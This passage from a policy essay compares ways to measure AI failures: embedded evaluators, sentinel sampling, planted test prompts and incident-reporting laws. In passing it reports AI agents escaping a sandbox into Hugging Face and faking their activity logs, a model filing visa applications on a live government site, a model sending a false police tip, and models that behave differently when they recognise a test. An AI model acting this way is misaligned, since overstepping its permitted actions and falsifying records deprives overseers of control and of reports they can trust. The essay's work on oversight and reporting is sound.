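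AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control, including during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests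 capture behaviour such as deception.

| Arrangement | Known amount of use | One case definition | Search for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis study at Michigan Medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes, for 11 months |
| METR at Anthropic | Probably obtainable | No, it makes broad risk assessments | Not its main task |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Perhaps, for internal use | Close, since it studies one kind of behaviour | For four months, within agreed limits |
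| Transluce at OpenAI | No, it reviews tests | No, it covers several behaviours | No |

Among the embedded evaluators, Apollo's project is the closest to a sentinel site. To make it one, the team would need to review a random sample of internal runs, publish the number reviewed, and continue after the four months. METR could do the same at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed incident reporting as one of the tasks of embedded evaluators.

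*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The lack of authority matters less for surveillance, since clinics that report influenza have no power over anyone either. A small staff limits how many sessions can be read, but the sample can still be useful. Six full-time reviewers could read about 10,800 five-minute sessions a month, and if they found no failures, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 3,600. Independence is the harder problem, because the company being monitored controls the evaluators' access and has an interest in the failure count.

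Access and publication rights are also narrower than the announcements suggested. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. A surveillance programme would need the company to agree beforehand not to redact the number of sessions, the number reviewed or the number of failures.

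Even with perfect access, these evaluators would cover two companies. They would miss a failure that arises only when a hospital connects a model to its own records system.

### Problems with sentinel data

Deployers that volunteer are probably more careful than average, so their failure rates would be lower than the average across all deployers. The French GPs who volunteered were fairly typical, but Souty and Boëlle call this unexpected, and only a few percent of GPs agree to take part. Weighting can correct for sector and size but hardly for carefulness. Trends are more reliable than levels if the same sites keep reporting. Suppose 20 sites have a failure rate of 1 percent and 10 have a rate of 4 percent, all used equally. If five of the worse sites drop out, the average falls from 2 to 1.6 percent although no system has improved. Analysts should therefore compare only sites that reported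 in both periods, or adjust the baseline for the sites that reported, as CDC does every week.

Staff who know that somebody may read their sessions might write clearer instructions or check the results more thoroughly. Selecting sessions for review only after they end at least prevents staff from taking special care with those sessions. Worse, staff might move awkward tasks to a personal account, so that neither the use nor the failure is recorded. An anonymous staff survey could show how common this is. If monitoring stops affecting how staff behave after a few months, analysts can discard the data from those months.

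Privacy is easier to protect at sentinel sites than in a provider's logs, because the reviewers can be hospital or school staff who already have permission to see the records, and only counts need to leave the site. Central rereading is an exception, and would need consent or careful editing of the records. Companies may object that a published failure rate helps competitors. The agency could publish results by sector and model version without naming sites, though people might guess which sites they were if a sector has only a few.

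Models can also change faster than sites report. A provider may replace a version after six weeks, by which time a monthly programme has published only one set of results. Labelling each session with its model version prevents analysts from mixing versions, and ILINet shows that weekly reports are feasible. But splitting 6,000 monthly reviews among three versions leaves 2,000 for each, and a short-lived fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy would be over before any report. Influenza sites have the same limitation. WHO states that its standards do not describe a system for rapidly detecting new strains, which requires immediate reports of unusual events.

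### Planted test prompts

A cheaper approach is to send the same test prompts to every site's AI system each week. Grading is quick because the agency knows the right answers, and the test prompts raise few privacy problems. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in the answers must come from the system or from chance, not from what users ask. Outsiders use similar repeated probing to detect unannounced model changes, but here the prompts pass through the site's own instructions, documents and software.

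The failure rate on planted prompts still applies only to those prompts. A call centre's AI might answer 98 percent of them correctly but constantly fail on a question that nobody thought to include, such as one about a new tariff. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem among the limits of testing finished models from outside.

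Planted prompts and random sampling work better together. If failures rise in both, the system has probably become worse. If they rise only in the random sample, people may have started to give the system harder work, or it may have developed a fault that the planted prompts do not cover. The site's records of task types can help distinguish these explanations.

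## Mandatory reporting of AI failures

Sentinel sites report voluntarily, but for some diseases, called notifiable diseases, governments make reporting a legal duty. In England, a doctor who suspects that a patient has measles must notify a named local official in writing within three days, or by telephone within 24 hours if the case is urgent. The doctor does not wait for laboratory confirmation. The rules for each notifiable disease specify what counts as a case, who must report it, to whom, and how soon.

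A legal duty raises reporting but rarely makes it complete. *Completeness of Notifiable Infectious Disease Reporting in the United States* (2002), a review by Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose, found that health departments received reports of 9 to 99 percent of cases, depending mostly on the disease. The average was 79 percent for AIDS, tuberculosis and sexually transmitted diseases as a group, and 49 percent for all other diseases. Doctors forget, don't know the rules, or assume that the laboratory has already reported the case.

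An AI company can fail to report for similar reasons, and it has a motive most doctors lack, because the report describes a fault in its own product. The duty to report also usually begins when the company discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has few to report. Penalties may do little to change this. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for failing to report, but it defines "large" as having annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine is always less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

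### The regimes compared

The table gives the main rules in outline, including whether companies must report exposure.

| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses | Internal use or testing | Exposure | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | No | No, only systems on the market | No | Not required |
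| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | "Serious incidents", with a similar definition | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Mostly no | Disputed | No | Not required |
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophe of certain kinds, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only the deception | Yes | No | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
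| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Only the deception | Yes | No | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
| US crash reports for automated vehicles (as amended in 2025) | Crash on a public road with injury, airbag deployment or more than minor damage | 5 days if severe, otherwise monthly | No | Test drives count | No | Individual reports, partly redacted |
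| California rules for testing self-driving cars (as in force through 2025) | Any collision with injury or damage | 10 days | Yearly list of disengagements | Test drives count | Yes, miles driven | Individual reports and mileage |
| US medical device reports | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | Yes, such malfunctions | Separate rules for trials | No | Individual reports |

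California's rules for self-driving tests are the only ones here that provide a denominator for calculating failure rates. They also cover disengagements, a kind of near miss in which the software hands back control or the safety driver takes over. But companies interpreted that term differently, so their disengagement rates were hard to compare.

The EU's Article 73 will probably produce few reports before the end of 2027. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted an amendment that postpones the main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its own date may not have moved, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the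 rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those delayed. Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The amendment also gives the EU's AI Office more of the supervision, including over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

#### One definition in three states

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

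- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

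Only the last item can be met without any harm. The statute's whistleblower rules use a wider definition, under which a theft of model weights also counts if it leads to loss of property. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts of $10 million, the theft would be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower rules, but the developer would not have to report it under the first item.

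The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* says the 72-hour reporting period begins once a developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This is closer to the English rule for measles and leaves developers less room to postpone a report until an investigation ends. Illinois will also have a 72-hour deadline from the start of 2027.

### What device reports reveal about AI

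Medical device reports are the longest record of mandatory reporting on AI products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes them in its MAUDE database. The threshold for reporting is lower than under the AI laws, since a manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm.

Readers of the reports often can't tell whether the AI was at fault. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues examined 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged 108 (25 percent) to be potentially related to the AI, and 148 (34 percent) had too little information to decide. The share related to AI could therefore be from 25 to 60 percent, without accounting for unreported failures.

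*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that problems with input data contributed to 82 percent of 266 reported events. Staff can easily notice a blurred or missing image, but if an algorithm overlooks a tumour on a good scan, the device appears to have worked, and the doctor may learn of the error a year later or never. The 82 percent is therefore weak evidence of how these devices fail, though it is a good indication of what people report. User errors accounted for only 7 percent of events but were about four times as likely to result in harm.

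In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues studied reports on about 950 devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market from 2010 to 2023. They similarly concluded that the FDA's MAUDE database is insufficient for assessing the devices' safety. For example, a device can slowly become less accurate as the mix of patients changes, without any single event that looks like a malfunction. The FDA warns that MAUDE can't establish how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and nobody records how often people use each device.

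A company could detect missed tumours by comparing a random sample of scans with later diagnoses. Mandatory reports can't replace that kind of search, however low the reporting threshold is.

### The law and the Hugging Face breach

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's law had been in force for six months. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the governor's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The office added that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

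Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the breach against the states' shared definition of a reportable incident. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the breach could qualify only under the item on deception. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, but doubted that the breach showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which that item also requires. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the breach was exempt because the law expressly excludes this kind of safety test. However, the statute excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability.

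When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception considerably stronger, but California's official had given his answer more than two weeks earlier. The underlying problem, which Arnold and Llerena had already identified, is that a developer may need a full investigation to know whether an event is reportable, even though reports are meant to prompt investigations.

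OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, though it may not have had to, because the breach caused no death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the European Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but that the guidance is not binding. It also says that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This was probably a less formal inquiry, because Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was still planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

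The public therefore learned of the breach from the victim and from OpenAI. An analyst who had only California's mandatory reports would presumably have counted no incidents. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

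### Federal steps in late 2026

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill out failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what followed. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and soon afterwards put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents.

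The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. This threshold is far lower than California's. The guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs and an analysis of the cause.

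The new terms differ from those used elsewhere. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. The visa applications look like a control incident under the federal guidance. They would be a near miss under the 2025 paper's definition if they harmed nobody, and they would almost certainly not be reportable in California.

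Congress has not made AI incident reporting mandatory. A House bill from June would require developers to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, with fines of up to $2 million (InternetUA, 2026, *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one with incident-reporting rules for advanced AI, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, lawmakers from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). At the end of that month, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires a company to report an AI breakout.

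### Near misses, secrets and safe harbours

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and trials of safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a report when an event is unexpected, shows dangerous capabilities or exposes a failure of safeguards. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting California's law into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the state will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

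Fuller reports also carry more legal risk for the companies that write them. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. A company that fears this may have lawyers draft a report that contains as little as possible, which present laws permit. California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether it involved internal use. The state exempts reports from public records requests because the legislature believes that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes going further, with protection from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

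#### Evidence from aviation

In 2001, a new Danish law required air traffic controllers to report errors, kept the reports confidential, and protected those who reported from punishment. Not reporting remained an offence. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from an aviation safety network, gives a count of 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The fairest comparison with the earlier 15 is the 40 to 50 reports of aircraft coming too close together, so like-for-like reporting roughly tripled. Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so the figures can't show how much each contributed.

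The threefold rise in aviation incident reports after Denmark introduced safe harbours does not mean that flying there became three times as dangerous. If a government introduces safe harbours for reporting AI failures, analysts will similarly have to start a new data series on that date, because the counts before and after will not be comparable.

NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for American pilots and removes their names from the reports. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA warns that its counts give only the minimum number of events. Confidentiality therefore seems to be very good at getting people to report errors, but the reports alone don't give a failure rate.

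The aviation evidence supports protecting reports of AI near misses more than reports of harm, because protecting a near-miss report doesn't cost a victim the chance to sue. Aviation also protects individual pilots and controllers, whereas an AI safe harbour would protect a company, which may respond differently. A reasonable compromise would bar courts from using a report but leave the underlying logs available to anyone the incident injured.

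#### Overload

An agency could receive more reports than it can read. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents produced about 200 moderate alerts a month. If ten companies each forwarded that many and an official spent an hour on each alert, the agency would need about a dozen full-time reviewers. A national government could afford that, but not the staff to review individual reports of bad chatbot answers, since one estimate puts harmful responses in American conversations about self-harm at 4 million a year.

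Health agencies avoid this problem by treating severe and common events differently. In the United States, each child's death from influenza is notifiable, while agencies track ordinary influenza through samples and weekly totals. AI developers could likewise report each break-in and send regular totals for common failures. Arnold and Llerena add that most incidents don't need a full report at once. A company could send a short notice while it deals with the incident and provide the details afterwards.

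Outsiders can use totals only if the agency publishes them. The FDA used to let some device makers report familiar malfunctions in summaries that did not appear in MAUDE, its public database. Kaiser Health News found in 2019 that MAUDE had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers from 2016, while the hidden database had nearly 10,000 malfunctions. The FDA ended the programme that year.

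### Thresholds and rates

A rule that requires reports only of near-catastrophic failures produces too few reports for useful statistics. Suppose such a rule averages one report a year, and officials treat four or more in a year as a warning. Chance would produce a false warning in about 2 percent of years. If the true rate doubled, the chance of reaching four reports in any year would still be only 14 percent, so the warning would take seven years on average. With a lower threshold that averages 100 reports a year, a doubling would be obvious within the first year.

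Rare reports can still be very valuable as case studies, as the investigation of the Hugging Face breach was.

Lower thresholds would give analysts a better count of failures, but to calculate a failure rate they also need to know how much the models were used, and none of the AI laws requires developers to report this. Reporting it would take little extra effort. Anthropic volunteered the total number of test runs when it disclosed its first three break-ins. Reports would be more useful if they also included the model version and the share of runs that the company monitored. If usage figures are commercially sensitive, the agency could keep them confidential and publish only the rates.

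By law, the yearly summaries from California and New York will cover incidents that each state's office has reviewed since its last report, so clearing a backlog could look like a surge in incidents. Sorting incidents by the date they occurred would avoid this, and both states already collect that date.

Neither state requires companies to report when they discovered an incident, although the delay before discovery can be the longest. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the delay between detection and notification, by several days at most. If reports included the dates of the incident, its discovery and the report itself, an analyst could estimate how many recent incidents companies have not yet discovered, and how many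 they have discovered but not yet reported.
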